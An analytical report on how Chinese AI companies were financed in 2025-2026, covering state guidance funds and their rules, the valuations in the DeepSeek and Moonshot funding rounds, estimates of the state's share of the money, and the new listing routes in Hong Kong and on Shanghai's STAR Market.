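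State-owned firms manage all three regional funds. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) lists CICC Capital for the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region, SDIC Unity Capital for the Yangtze River Delta, and Shenzhen Capital Group for the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. Shenzhen Capital Group, which had advertised for lawyers to handle its many buyback cases, now manages a fund with one of the longest investment horizons in China.

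Reports of the regional funds' size conflict. China Daily gave more than 50 billion yuan each, while *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) gave the same figure for all three combined. The higher figure was slightly premature, because the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund had registered only 29.6 billion yuan before its investors raised the amount to 50 billion on 28 February 2026. Liu reported that each of the three funds had passed 50 billion by early March.

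The national fund will last 20 years, with ten for investing and ten for exits, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). Sub-funds must put at least 70% of their capital into seed-stage and early-stage companies, and their average size may not exceed 1 billion yuan, which also limits the size of deals. A 1 billion yuan fund that backs 20 companies can invest about 50 million yuan in each, which is useful to a new robotics company but trivial to a large developer of AI models.

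Officials also dropped the most common local condition. Bai Jingyu of the Commission said the fund would have no mandatory geographic reinvestment requirements (Xinhua, *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation*, 2025). Guo Fangming of the finance ministry compared the fund to an angel investor that absorbs early risks. Guo told reporters that the ministry will judge it by policy results and compliance, not by the profit or loss of a single project or year.

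At the launch, the regional funds signed agreements with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies or projects, covering chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces and aerospace as well as AI. Zhu described these as already formed, but Ouyang called them statements of intent. By August 2026, Wang counted only "over 25 deals". This suggests that little of the money behind the AI boom in the first half of 2026 had come through this fund, though the pace is not slow for a fund with ten years to invest. The fund's announcement may have mattered more than its investments, as a sign of which industries the state would support.

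### How 100 billion yuan is supposed to become a trillion

Officials expect the state's 100 billion yuan to mobilise a trillion, but they have used the larger figure in two ways. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reports that in early 2025 they expected to draw in nearly a trillion yuan of regional and private capital, on top of the state's money. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) reports that a science ministry official later estimated the whole fund at a trillion yuan, which would include the state's 100 billion.

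The published rules allow a rough calculation, assuming the national company puts all its money into the regional funds, each regional fund reaches 50 billion yuan, and the regional funds put exactly 80% of their money into sub-funds. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds, with an average size of at most 1 billion yuan.

| Tier | Money at this tier | Multiple of the central government's money |
|---|---|---|
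| National fund company | 100 billion yuan | 1 |
| Three regional funds | 150 billion yuan | 1.5 |
| Regional funds' direct investments | 30 billion yuan | 0.3 |
| 600 sub-funds, with 120 billion from the regional funds | Up to 600 billion yuan | 6 |

The regional funds would supply a fifth of the sub-funds' capital, which is consistent with the rule that they never be a sub-fund's largest investor. Companies would receive at most 630 billion yuan, before management fees. To reach a trillion yuan, the regional funds would need about 970 sub-funds of the maximum average size, or officials would have to count money that other investors put into the same companies. The capital of all three tiers adds up to only 850 billion yuan, even though that total counts some of the money two or three times.

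Even a multiple of six would be well above the four or so that Wei Wei, Chen Xiao and colleagues estimated for guidance funds.

Much of the added money, which officials call social capital, will also come from the state. When the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund grew by about 20 billion yuan in February, for example, several financial institutions joined as investors, including three insurers. Liu found that all three insurers belong to the group around China Investment Corporation, the sovereign wealth fund that also owns CICC Capital, which manages the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund. The same group holds 90% of the company that took over as general partner that month, and Beijing's own investment bodies hold the other 10%. Central, Shanghai and Anhui state companies own the Yangtze River Delta fund's management company, according to company records cited by Zhitong Caijing (2025).

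The wider market gives some indication of how much private money will reach the sub-funds, though the amount is uncertain. State-linked investors supplied 81% of the capital that limited partners put into Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2025, according to Boullenois and colleagues. If the sub-funds attract the same mix, about 114 billion of their 600 billion yuan will be private. Each yuan from the central government would then bring in a little over one yuan of private money, compared with the nine or ten that the headline figure implies. The 81% includes investors that the state only partly owns, so this estimate of private money is somewhat low if they are counted as private.

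On the same numbers, if a sub-fund of 1 billion yuan lost half its money, the regional fund would lose 100 million, of which the central government would bear about 67 million. The sub-fund's other investors would lose the remaining 400 million. With the market's usual mix of investors, state-linked bodies would bear about 405 million of the 500 million loss and private investors 95 million. Some of the state-linked losses would fall on insurers, whose investment money comes largely from policyholders' premiums.

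Money from insurers and state companies still helps start-ups, because it might otherwise have gone into bonds or property. But these investors provide little of the outside judgment that guidance funds are supposed to attract. A state insurer that invests alongside its sister company, in a fund that the central government wants to succeed, is less likely to refuse an inflated price than a private investor with its own money at stake.

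### What the new rules change

The central government also tried to get the existing funds to invest for longer. He Jie, the political adviser, told Yang that many guidance funds invested in the same fields, attracted too little outside money and interfered with trade between regions. In January 2025 the State Council responded with its first national guidelines devoted to such funds, the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025). A year later the Commission and three ministries published working measures on where the funds may invest, and the Commission added a system for scoring the funds.

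| Subject | State Council guidance, January 2025 | Scoring system, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinvestment requirements | Encourages governments to lower or drop them | 3 points for having none, 0 for a ratio above 1.5 |
| Use of funds to attract companies | Forbids setting up funds for this purpose | 3 points for not requiring companies to relocate, otherwise 0 |
| Time horizon | Lets governments relax limits on venture funds' life and assess them over longer periods | 5 points if at least 70% goes to early-stage and small companies, or the average investment lasts at least five years |
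| Losses | Tells governments to tolerate normal risk and not to judge by one project or year | Gives little weight to financial results |

The scores in the table come from Zhang Chi's *新规破解科创投资痛点* (2026), a commentary for the rating agency Lianhe. Policy goals account for 60% of the marks and the choice of suitable industries and locations for another 30%. The Commission sends the results to provincial governments and financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *China issues government investment fund evaluation rules* (2026). A low score could therefore make it harder for a fund to raise money.

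The guidance also tries to shorten the chain of funds that turns long-term money into short-term money. Sub-funds should in principle invest directly in companies, not in other funds. Management fees should normally depend on the money investors have paid in or the fund has invested, which gives managers less reason to gather commitments and leave them idle. County governments need approval from a higher level to start a fund, and no government should run two funds in the same field.

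A fund that keeps the old conditions, insisting on both heavy reinvestment and relocation, loses only 6 points out of 100. It can earn 10 by placing at least 90% of its investments in industries on its province's official list. A mayor who wants a robot factory before leaving office would probably accept the 6-point loss.

The test of patience is also easy to pass. A fund earns all 5 points if it invests 70% of its money in early-stage and small companies, even if it sells its stakes after two years. It earns another 5 points for raising at least half its capital from outside the government budget, although outside investors often want returns sooner. Shanghai's 10 billion yuan fund for future industries has a 15-year life and is entirely government-funded, according to China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025). It seems to be the kind of patient investor the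 Politburo asked for, but it would not earn the points for outside capital.

### Whether the rules reach the causes of short horizons

A longer-lived national fund gives companies more time only if the sub-funds that invest in them also last longer. Some cities have moved in this direction. In May 2025 Xiamen's government raised the maximum life of some of the funds it invests in to 12 years, a real improvement on the seven that a sub-fund often has. It also allowed city money to make up as much as 70% of their capital and let managers decide quickly on investments below 5 million yuan. But for another of its funds, Xiamen planned a "horse race" between managers, whose results would decide how much public money each gets later. One of the criteria is how many projects set up in the city. This gives managers much the same reason to bring companies to Xiamen as a reinvestment requirement would.

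Other cities kept the requirement. In July 2025, six months after the State Council's guidance, an AI-focused fund in Ma'anshan, Anhui province, invited managers to apply for money. Sub-funds had to register in one city district and invest 1.2 times the fund's contribution there. Investment in companies from elsewhere counted if they moved in and promised to stay for five years. The fund's notice gave attracting investment and talent as a reason for these terms. The notice shows that the guidance alone was not enough, but it came before the scoring system and so can't show how cities behaved afterwards. Under the scoring system, a ratio of 1.2 would still avoid the score of zero given to ratios above 1.5.

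The national venture fund sets no such terms itself, but other investors can still impose them on its sub-funds. Suppose a regional fund supplies 20% of a sub-fund's capital and a city supplies 40%. If the city applies Ma'anshan's ratio of 1.2, the sub-fund must invest 48% of its capital there. The rule that the regional fund may never be the largest investor was meant to keep the state's role modest. But it means some other investor must hold a larger stake, and in the current market that investor will often be a local government or a state company.

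By 2026 some local governments were copying the new rules into their own. Regulations that Shanghai's Huangpu district revised in July ban duplicate guidance funds for the same field and stage of investment. Chongqing's government went further in February by regulating funds that state companies finance as well as those the city finances from its budget. The national working measures define a government investment fund by its use of budget money, so funds that state companies finance from their own earnings appear to fall outside them, which is a large gap given how much those companies invest.

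Local governments also continued to set targets that reward speed. Shenzhen's *深圳市促进风投创投高质量发展行动方案（2025－2026）* (2025) is a plan for developing patient capital, but it set goals for the end of 2026, less than two years away. The city wanted more than 10,000 registered funds and one of the country's highest totals for exits through listings and other routes. In April 2026 Dongguan's government announced measures to make state funds invest earlier and for longer, and set a target of at least 10 billion yuan in direct-investment state funds by 2028. These targets do not force anyone to sell a particular company, and exits give funds money to invest again. But officials can show such results before moving to another post, and none of the new fund rules changes how often they move.

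Redemption clauses remain largely untouched. Zhang expects the ban on debt disguised as equity to free companies from fixed repayments, but the working measures only bar funds from using such arrangements to add to local governments' hidden debts. A clause that makes a founder buy back a city's shares creates a debt for the founder, not the city, so it does not seem to break this rule. In June 2026 the State Council promised wider action against disguised loans, but officials have little reason to give up the clause until detailed rules appear.

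The promise to tolerate losses also depends on local governments. The State Council encouraged them to write rules that excuse officials who acted diligently, and Shanghai has done so for its state companies. Zhou Xiaoqing's commentary *加速政府投资基金的规范化及市场化运营* (2025) describes the difficulty for officials, who must preserve the value of state assets while supplying patient capital.

The June 2026 document may have made officials more cautious again. According to Dagong, it barred counties in principle from setting up new funds and described some private funds as tools of hidden corruption. An honest official whose investment fails now has to show that the loss was normal, while investigators are looking for abnormal ones. The easiest way to do that is still to have a redemption clause and sue to enforce it.

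## The funding surge of 2026 and who paid for it

The national venture capital guidance fund had barely begun to invest when funding for Chinese AI companies surged. The companies raised more than 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to data from the start-up database ITjuzi cited in Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). Lee (2026), in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, puts the first quarter at over 110 billion yuan, up 185% on a year earlier, which leaves almost 200 billion for the second quarter.

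Much of the jump came from one deal, the roughly 50 billion yuan that the model maker DeepSeek raised in June. That is about a quarter of the second-quarter total if ITjuzi counted the round in full. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who already controlled the company, supplied 20 billion yuan of the round, so his investment may account for around 6% of the money Chinese AI companies raised in the half-year.

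The total seems about right. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the capital's AI companies raised over 95 billion yuan in the same six months, more than 30% of the national total. That implies a national total of at most a little over 300 billion yuan. This is only weak confirmation, because the city may have used ITjuzi's data.

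Private equity and venture fundraising grew across the wider market too. It reached 1.05 trillion yuan, apparently in the first half of the year, up about 50% from a year earlier, according to a machine-written summary that Caixin attached to its analysis *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026).

### Why the totals differ

The American data firm PitchBook counts far less money. Using its records, Tng and George (2026) find in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* that Chinese AI deals were worth $10.5 billion in 2025, less than half the 2021 peak of $23.3 billion.

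| What the figure counts | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for Chinese AI companies | Over 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) | First half of 2026 | Yicai Global |
| Funding for Chinese AI start-ups | Over 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) | First quarter of 2026 | Lee |
| Venture deals in Chinese AI | $9.1 billion | 1 January to 12 April 2026 | Tng and George |
| Venture deals in Chinese AI | $10.5 billion | 2025 | Tng and George |
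| Private investment in Chinese AI | $12.4 billion | 2025 | Lee |
| Private investment in American AI | $285.9 billion | 2025 | Lee |

Lee's total is almost twice PitchBook's for nearly the same months of early 2026. This is probably partly because many Chinese companies announce a round without saying how much they raised, and a local data provider may be better at finding out the amount or more willing to estimate it. The totals also depend on what counts as an AI company. PitchBook's list of the largest deals includes an electric car maker, and the Chinese totals include robot companies.

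PitchBook also lists a $700 million raise by DeepSeek in August 2025, which looks like a mistake because DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026. That entry is about 7% of PitchBook's 2025 total. Still, PitchBook's data also show AI companies' share of Chinese venture deal value rising, from 19.6% in 2025 to 38.1% in the first months of 2026.

American AI companies raised far more than Chinese ones on any of these measures. Private investment in 2025 was 23 times higher in the United States, according to figures Lee takes from Stanford University's AI Index. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups. Lee notes that the two first-quarter figures come from datasets with different methods, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. These totals exclude what large technology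 groups in both countries spend on their own AI.

The comparison is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies were overpriced, because a small market can have a bubble and investors can overpay for a company that raises much less than OpenAI. The prices, and how investors agreed to them, are better evidence.

### Deadlines of three days

Start-ups used to finish one funding round before starting the next. By May 2026, many were running three at once, with one closing, another being vetted by investors and a third in early talks. Wang Jie, an investor in the model maker Moonshot AI, described this change in *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, a Caixin cover story by Gu, Guan and colleagues. Wang said valuations in overlapping rounds could differ by as much as threefold.

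Suppose a company is selling shares at a valuation of 1 billion yuan while discussing a later round at 2 billion. An investor who joins the first round can expect the stake to double in value on paper within weeks, even if the company does nothing in the meantime. The investor therefore has a strong reason to sign before examining the company properly. But if the second round falls through, the investor has paid a price that depended on it.

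Companies used this to set the terms. Cong Yonggang of Fosun Capital said they now quote investors different prices for signing within three days, seven days or a month. Investors used to be the ones who could negotiate, Cong said, but now they sometimes felt more like service providers.

Several investors quoted by Yicai Global thought the bubble was healthy, or at least tolerable. Yuan Bing, chairman of TCL Capital, said that in a young industry "a bubble actually represents a vibrant state" and that inactivity would be more worrying. Benjamin Zhou of Jinqiu Capital said some companies in the firm's portfolio were pursuing two or three funding rounds at once, although their fundamentals had changed little. Zhou thought this could be healthy because the money helps the industry develop and rewards early investors.

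These investors already own shares in AI companies, so they gain when others pay more. Their argument may be right for the industry, since a robotics engineer can do useful work with money from an investor who overpaid. But Zhou's observation about fundamentals is still evidence of a bubble in the ordinary sense. If a company has hardly changed and its price has multiplied, the increase probably came from demand for the shares.

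Some funds also used the new rounds to get cash. Alan Song of SoftBank China Capital said that once a company's valuation has risen far enough, a fund needs to sell at least part of its old shares to return money to its limited partners. The company receives no money from such a sale, so the sale resembles the flower game more than an ordinary funding round does. Selling is also sensible for a fund that has to return cash before its term ends, and it does not show that Song thinks the shares are overpriced.

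### Moonshot: five prices in seven months

The overlapping funding rounds could quickly raise a company's valuation, as they did for Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. A pre-money valuation is what investors agree a company is worth before their money goes in, and a post-money valuation includes the new money.

| Round | Money | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion post-money | Tng and George |
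| January 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion post-money | Tng and George |
| Opened early 2026, closed June | $2 billion sought | $20 billion post-money | Gu and colleagues |
| Opened June 2026, closed July | Over $3.5 billion | $35 billion post-money | Li Yutong |
| Opened July 2026 | Not announced | $50 billion pre-money | Li Yutong |

The dates and valuations of the early rounds are uncertain. Gu and colleagues report that Moonshot completed a round at an $8 billion valuation in late February, which may be the January round in the table with a different valuation. Within weeks Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $17 billion, and half a month later, $18 billion.

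Moonshot meant to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in its July round, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), which gives the valuation in its title in Singapore dollars. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and investors offered so much that it closed the round early. Li Yutong (2026), in *Kimi完成F轮超35亿美元融资，投后估值涨至350亿美元*, reported that Moonshot then brought forward the next round, its last before a planned Hong Kong listing. The asking price was now $50 billion, which would give anyone who had bought at $35 billion a paper gain of 43% if new investors agreed to pay it.

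Revenue growth accounts for a good part of the increase in Moonshot's valuation. The company's annual recurring revenue, roughly its latest monthly sales times twelve, reached $100 million around the end of February. Moonshot told investors that it had passed $300 million by mid-June, according to Li's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (2026). Over the same period, the valuation rose from $8 billion to $31.5 billion, or from 80 times revenue to about 105 times. With PitchBook's $10 billion as the starting valuation, the multiple hardly changed.

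But Moonshot's price of 80 times revenue was already very high. Gu and colleagues report that Anthropic, whose valuation was also rising fast, had a pre-money valuation of $900 billion on annual recurring revenue of about $45 billion, or 20 times. Moonshot's investors needed either its sales to keep multiplying for several years or a buyer who believed they would. The company's planned listing could let them sell within months, before they knew whether that growth would happen.

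Moonshot has a mix of investors, including Alibaba, a large shareholder since 2024. *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites Moonshot's January round as an example of deals anchored by state-backed capital, but doesn't name a state investor in it. The clearest state intervention it describes came in late April, when China's central planning agency told Moonshot, its rival StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without clearance.

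### DeepSeek: who put in the 50 billion yuan

DeepSeek had long avoided outside investors, and Liang's hedge fund paid for its research. When it began looking for money in April 2026, its reported valuation rose from $10 billion to $20 billion within three weeks and to between $45 billion and $50 billion by 6 May. DeepSeek's business can't have changed that much so quickly. The first figure may have been a poor guess, since no outsider had ever bought a share.

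In May, Lazarus and others reported that the Big Fund, the state's chip investor, would lead the round, and Lazarus wrote that the money had come from the Chinese government. But after the deal closed, Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang had been the largest investor. Chen Jia (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, gives the individual amounts, citing a report in the American technology publication The Information.

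| Investor | Type | Amount in yuan | Share of 50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder | 20 billion | 40% |
| Tencent | Technology group | 10 billion | 20% |
| CATL | Private battery maker | 5 billion | 10% |
| JD.com and NetEase | Technology groups | 3 billion each | 12% |
| IDG Capital | Venture firm | 3 billion | 6% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | State fund | 1 billion | 2% |
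| Others | Not named | About 5 billion | 10% |

The founder and four private companies therefore supplied at least 41 of the 50 billion yuan. Even if all of the unnamed money and all of IDG's came from the state, the state's share would be at most about 18%. The Big Fund's money probably did reach DeepSeek through the national AI fund, since the Big Fund seems to have supplied nearly all of that fund's capital, but the national AI fund's investment was only 2% of the round.

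The terms were also unusual. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes in DeepSeek, and they could not sell for five years. Liang's team also checked who each fund's limited partners were. In return, investors got financial information and the right to invest first in later rounds. People close to Liang said the five-year rule was meant to keep out investors who wanted quick returns.

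This rule makes it much harder to buy into DeepSeek just to resell the stake quickly. Investors who can't sell until 2031 have to care what the company will be worth then, although they can still hope that someone else will pay more at that point. DeepSeek's investors accepted the rule even though Chinese funds normally demand a redemption clause from the founder. Few other founders could have insisted on it, because few have 20 billion yuan of their own to invest.

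The national AI fund, which the government describes as a patient investor, was the only outside investor that could sell its DeepSeek shares at any time. It was also the only one that bought its shares directly and received votes. The fund may have wanted the votes more than the freedom to sell, since a direct stake gives the state a say in a company it considers strategic. Its influence was much larger than its 2% share of the money invested.

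DeepSeek's reasons for raising money also had little to do with industrial policy. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that the trigger was Anthropic's April preview of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities (*Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek*, 2026). A venture investor told Gu and colleagues that DeepSeek needed money for more research and shares with a recognised price to keep staff while competitors were going public.

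DeepSeek began a second round within weeks of the first. According to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026), it was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, but suspended the deal in July, partly because Liang was frustrated that comments from investor meetings had appeared online. When the deal resumed, investors wanted to put in far more. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that the target rose from 50 billion to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion yuan.

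Company records from November point to a post-money valuation for DeepSeek of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised about 105.5 billion yuan. That implies a pre-money valuation of 510 billion yuan, only 6% above the minimum DeepSeek had wanted in July, although it raised about ten times as much. Moonshot had responded to strong demand mainly by raising its price, while DeepSeek sold more shares. DeepSeek's valuation was still high, at roughly 92 times its annualised revenue of $1 billion.

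State companies played a larger part in this round. Tencent and funds backed by CATL each contributed 10 billion yuan, about 9.6% of the total. China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-controlled broker, each contributed about 7.7%. China Telecom also invested. The known state share rose from 2% in June to at least 15% in the autumn, and more of it came from state companies than from guidance funds.

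If DeepSeek's shares fell to half of what the autumn investors paid, Tencent and the CATL funds would each lose about 5 billion yuan on their autumn purchases, and China Mobile and the Citic entity about 4 billion each. If Jiang's post-money valuation of 400 billion yuan for the June round is right and DeepSeek issued no other shares between June and the autumn, Liang would lose around 7 billion of the 20 billion invested in June. The national AI fund would lose less than 0.4 billion.

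### How much of the AI money is state money

Nobody seems to have published the state's share of the money that AI companies received in 2026, and the high figures in the debate about state capital do not measure it.

| What the figure measures | State share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New commitments to private equity and venture funds | Over 90% | 2025 | Chen |
| New limited partner capital | 81% | 2025 | Boullenois and colleagues |
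| Capital under management, by type of manager | 71% | First half of 2026 | Yue |
| Han Kun's deals with a state-linked investor | Nearly 40% of deals | 2025 | Han Kun |
| AI deals with a government-linked investor | About 14% of deals | 2025 | Tng and George |
| Money in DeepSeek's first round | 2% known | June 2026 | Chen Jia |

The first two rows describe money going into funds, and both include investors that the state only partly owns.

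According to the machine-written summary of Yue's article, just over a third of fund managers had state backing, and they managed 71% of the capital. The 71% figure comes from Zero2IPO but appears only in that summary, so it is less reliable than the other figures.

A figure of that size is plausible because capital under management includes money that funds raised years ago, when private investors supplied a larger share. The measure also classifies firms by who backs the manager, so an independent venture firm counts as private even if a city government and two state banks supplied all the money it invests.

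PitchBook's analysts counted a little over 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, or 14% of the 1,013 AI deals that year. Like Han Kun's figure, this share probably misses state money that reaches companies through independent funds. It also gives a 1 million yuan investment the same weight as a 1 billion yuan investment. PitchBook lists 1,205 deals with venture firms, more than the total number of deals, so it may have counted investors instead of deals. If so, the share of deals with a named government-linked investor could be below 14%.

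A hypothetical funding round shows how a very high figure for the state's share and a fairly low one can both be correct. A robot company raises 1 billion yuan. A technology group invests 500 million, the founder 100 million, and a city's guidance fund 100 million. The remaining 300 million comes from an independent venture fund that got 80% of its money from state investors.

The guidance fund is the only state investor named in the deal, and it supplied 10% of the money. Tracing the venture fund's money to its limited partners adds 240 million of state money, which brings the state's share to 34%. The state supplied 340 million of the 400 million that came through funds, or 85%. People who cite this kind of figure as the state's share of all AI investment leave out the money from the technology group and the founder.

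The same method gives a rough estimate for the first half of 2026, when AI funding totaled 300 billion yuan. DeepSeek raised 50 billion of that, including 1 billion known to be state money, and other companies raised about 250 billion. If half of the other companies' 250 billion came through funds, and state investors supplied 81% of those funds' capital, the state provided about 34% of all AI funding. If three-quarters came through funds, the state provided about 51%.

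The state probably supplied between a third and a half of the money. This estimate could be too high because some of the funds raised their money before the state became so dominant, or too low because it leaves out state companies that bought shares directly. Its largest weakness is that nobody knows how much of the money came through funds.

The share must also vary by type of company. PitchBook finds that government-linked investors are unusually active in AI chips, while venture firms still do most of the software deals. Industrial companies are prominent investors in model makers. Gu and colleagues reported in May that StepFun expected to raise nearly $2.5 billion from investors including the electronics manufacturers Huaqin and Longcheer, and Hong Kong Investment Corporation, which the Hong Kong government owns. The manufacturers may want StepFun's models for their own devices, which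 would give them a reason to invest besides reselling their shares.

Who bears the losses depends on where the money came from. If Tencent or Alibaba overpays for a model maker, the loss falls on its shareholders, and both companies have large profits to absorb it. A loss at China Mobile falls partly on the state and partly on the other investors who own its shares. When an independent venture fund loses state money, the public bears the loss even though no state investor is named in the deal.

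Wang's argument therefore needs one qualification. State capital did dominate the funds that invest in most start-ups, and it set many of their investment conditions. But the largest AI deal of the first half of 2026, DeepSeek's, was mostly private money, and the company's founder wrote the terms. Industrial policy explains the funding of a robot start-up in Hefei much better than it explains DeepSeek's.

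### Document No. 54 and the new fund managers

The private side of the fund industry shrank while AI funding grew. Jerry Bai of Glory Ventures told Gu and colleagues that yuan limited partners were more abundant than at any time in the past five years, and the new money came mainly from state-backed ones. But a partner at the consultancy Bain said the ten largest managers took about 80% of the money raised in 2025, up from about 30% in 2022. Managers as a group were still seeking 2.5 times as much money as limited partners had to offer.

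The State Council then made it harder to become a private fund manager. Its June 2026 directive on private funds, Document No. 54, aims to weed out weak, speculative and fraudulent firms. Yue reports that the Asset Management Association of China registered no new private equity or venture capital managers that month, for the first time since registration began 12 years earlier.

The details come from the machine-written summary of Yue's article and need the same caution as the 71% figure. A new firm must pass a "comprehensive assessment and consultation" by local financial and securities regulators before it can register. The regulators ask who its limited partners will be and which companies it plans to buy. An independent team usually can't answer, because limited partners want to know that the firm will get its licence before they commit money.

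A firm set up by a state company does not have this problem. Its parent can promise the first money and often supply the first deals, and regulators can look to the parent if something goes wrong. The rule can therefore favour the state without mentioning ownership. Most of the four managers the association approved in July had ties to state-owned logistics or state-backed manufacturing.

The directive can't have caused the whole decline. The summary gives 18 cancelled registrations for every new one in the first half of 2026, and the directive came out only in June. Regulators had already been tightening the rules, and many private firms had run out of money or reached the end of their funds' terms. Some of the firms that disappeared were probably the frauds that the State Council wanted to remove.

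It also had little to do with who paid for the surge in the first half, because firms that already had a licence could go on investing. Its effect will come later, when today's independent funds close and fewer new ones replace them. Yue expects state-backed managers to gain power and argues that policy-driven capital is already producing concentrated bubbles in technology. Managers owned by a state company have less freedom than independent ones to invest elsewhere when they think a favoured industry is overpriced, and any loss they make falls largely on the public.

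## Opening the stock market to AI companies, January to August 2026

The investors who funded the 2026 surge will eventually need to sell their shares, usually on the stock market. When mainland listings slowed after August 2023, older funds struggled to repay their limited partners, and companies that missed listing deadlines faced buyback claims. In 2026, Hong Kong and then Shanghai made it easier for AI companies to list.

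### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax, two makers of large language models, listed first. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had raised more than 10 billion yuan by April 2025, partly from state-backed investors such as Zhongguancun Science City and the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, according to The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025). That month it began preparing to list, without naming an exchange. Its shares started trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax's followed a day later. Osawa, a reporter at The Information, had described the two as competing to be the first AI model providers on any stock market, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

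Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion ($558 million) and MiniMax about HK$4.8 billion ($619 million). Both companies' losses far exceeded their revenue. Zhipu lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million, but more than half of that loss came from how it accounted for early investors' shares. The investors could redeem these shares, so MiniMax had to count them as a debt, which grew as its valuation rose. The shares became ordinary shares when MiniMax listed, which ended these accounting losses.

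MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day of trading, and Zhipu's rose 13%. Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, told AFP that the listings showed both the revenue such companies could earn and the "fundamental challenges" they faced.

Hong Kong had created a route for companies like these in 2023 by adding Chapter 18C to its listing rules. The chapter covers "specialist technology" businesses that can't meet the exchange's ordinary profit tests. A company needs an expected market value of at least HK$4 billion if its yearly revenue is HK$250 million or more, and at least HK$8 billion if its revenue is lower. Experienced independent investors must also have bought a substantial stake well before the company applies.

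The listings gave investors a benchmark for valuing private AI companies. By May, both companies traded at more than 100 times their annual recurring revenue, compared with 20 to 30 times for Anthropic, according to Caixin Global (2026). Moonshot had about $100 million in recurring revenue when it raised money at an $8 billion valuation in February, a multiple of about 80. An investor could therefore see Moonshot as about a fifth cheaper than its listed rivals.

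Those public prices were an unreliable measure of the companies' value, because Zhipu and MiniMax had each sold less than a tenth of their shares when they listed. As in a private funding round, a small number of buyers set the price for the whole company. Investors probably wouldn't have bought the remaining shares at 100 times revenue.

High share prices helped Zhipu raise about HK$31.4 billion in July by selling more shares, around seven times what it had raised in January. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3* treats this ability to sell more shares after listing as an advantage that Moonshot had underrated. At the end of 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that the company held more than 10 billion yuan in cash, could still raise plenty privately and was in no hurry to list. By August, the company was telling investors that it expected to go public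 within six months.

### What the fifth listing standard requires

To list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a company must meet one of several financial standards. The first four require profit or revenue. The fourth, for example, requires an expected market value of 3 billion yuan and revenue of 300 million yuan in the latest year. The fifth has no profit or revenue requirement, but the company needs a higher expected market value, official approval of its main business or products, a large potential market and evidence of progress.

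In practice the fifth standard had been for biomedicine. A drug developer usually had to show that regulators had cleared at least one of its main drugs for phase 2 trials. Only about 20 companies listed this way after the board opened in 2019, and none did for nearly two years after June 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai's Star Market to Launch 'Growth Tier' to Back Tech Startups*. In June 2025 the China Securities Regulatory Commission said it would reopen the route and extend it to other industries, including AI. The exchange then put unprofitable companies into a separate "growth tier", starting with the 32 already on the board, according to Global Times' *SSE releases guidelines on setting up of a sci-tech growth tier* (2025). The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025) wrote detailed rules for commercial rocket companies that December.

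On 17 June 2026 the regulator's chairman, Wu Qing, told a financial forum in Shanghai that the standard would now also cover developers of large AI models. The exchange published the conditions the same day, and they took effect immediately. The table summarises them from the official text, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*. The market value threshold comes from Shen's *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*.

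| Subject | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Expected market value | At least 4 billion yuan ($591 million) |
| Business | Independent development of large models, model services or model applications, in an area that national policy encourages |
| Technology | A clear advantage, a major research result or leadership of a key national AI task |
| Progress | At least one large-model product already launched and in large-scale use |
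| Approval | The permits, assessments and filings that the law requires |
| Position | A prominent place in the industry and recognition from the market |
| Prospects | A clear target market with large demand, and a definite plan for making money |
| Compliance | National security, data and intellectual property rules, plus technology export and data transfer rules for any foreign business |

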